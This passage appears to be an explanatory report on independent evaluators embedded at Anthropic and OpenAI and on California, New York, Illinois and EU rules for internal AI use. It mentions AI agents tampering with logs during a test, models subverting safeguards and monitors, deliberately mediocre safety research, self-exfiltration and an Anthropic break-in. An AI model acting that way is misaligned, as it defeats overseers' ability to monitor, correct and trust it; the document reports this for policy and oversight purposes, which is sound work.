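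Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's reason, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that it cannot publish some safety evidence because that would help criminals or competitors, but outsiders can examine the evidence and report what they conclude.

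How well this works depends on what the company removes. In METR's November assessment of automated research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but cannot check whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

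A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and the company declined on 4 December. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case for not publishing commercial details, but not for refusing to share them with Parliament in confidence, and requested a copy by 11 December. His argument seems sound, since Anthropic's stated worry was that publication would help other developers.

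Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators in September. OpenAI then set out four areas and seven principles for such work, which include time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming four assessors:

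- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, including during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. It has a preliminary agreement to stress-test the monitors as well.
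- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's assignment is the closest to Anthropic's idea of sabotage, and its terms are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo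 can explain its limits in this way.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are more restrictive. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can see the report in advance and ask for redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This limits what the public can learn about sabotage risk, because those models have the most access and the least outside scrutiny. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce is unpaid and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

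Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Anthropic's staff report strange model behaviour on Slack, among other places. An evaluator who can't read such reports has to rely on monitors or on what selected employees mention. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

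In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. However, he thinks the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, and he compares Goodfire's part to contract work.

Anthropic also has unsettled questions about evaluators' independence. It holds that evaluators should have no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially. But it is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to pay for such work, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. So far, both developers have helped to write the agreements that give evaluators access.

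### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses developers' use of AI models inside their own companies. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework, which must cover how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

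These developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law lets each developer decide what to promise in its framework, so one that promised little monitoring could do little and still comply. The law does not require developers to log their agents' sessions, check a minimum share of them or have a person review flags within a set time.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits some sabotage pathways better than others. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Self-exfiltration fits this definition easily, but if a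 model deliberately did mediocre safety research for years, that would be hard to describe as a single incident, even though it might make one more likely.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident require actual harm, but one kind that is close to sabotage does not. It occurs when a model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception is exempt. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a test meant to measure hacking, so the exemption would probably not apply to them. Whether their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is debatable.

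SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to undergo independent audits.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, including on internal use. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can establish whether a company did the monitoring it promised, but an audit is less useful if the promise was vague.

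Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and mentions misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources. Its security measures treat a model as a possible insider threat that could copy itself out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage. Signatories also agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

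The code gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights. But the code lists monitoring of inputs and outputs as only one possible safeguard, and sets no minimum for internal agents. It is also unclear whether the code covers models that are never sold. The introductory text of the AI Act exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

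The incident rules in California, New York and the EU all depend on the developer discovering the incident. If Anthropic's January break-in had met California's definition, the 15-day reporting period would have started only in August, when staff came across the transcript.
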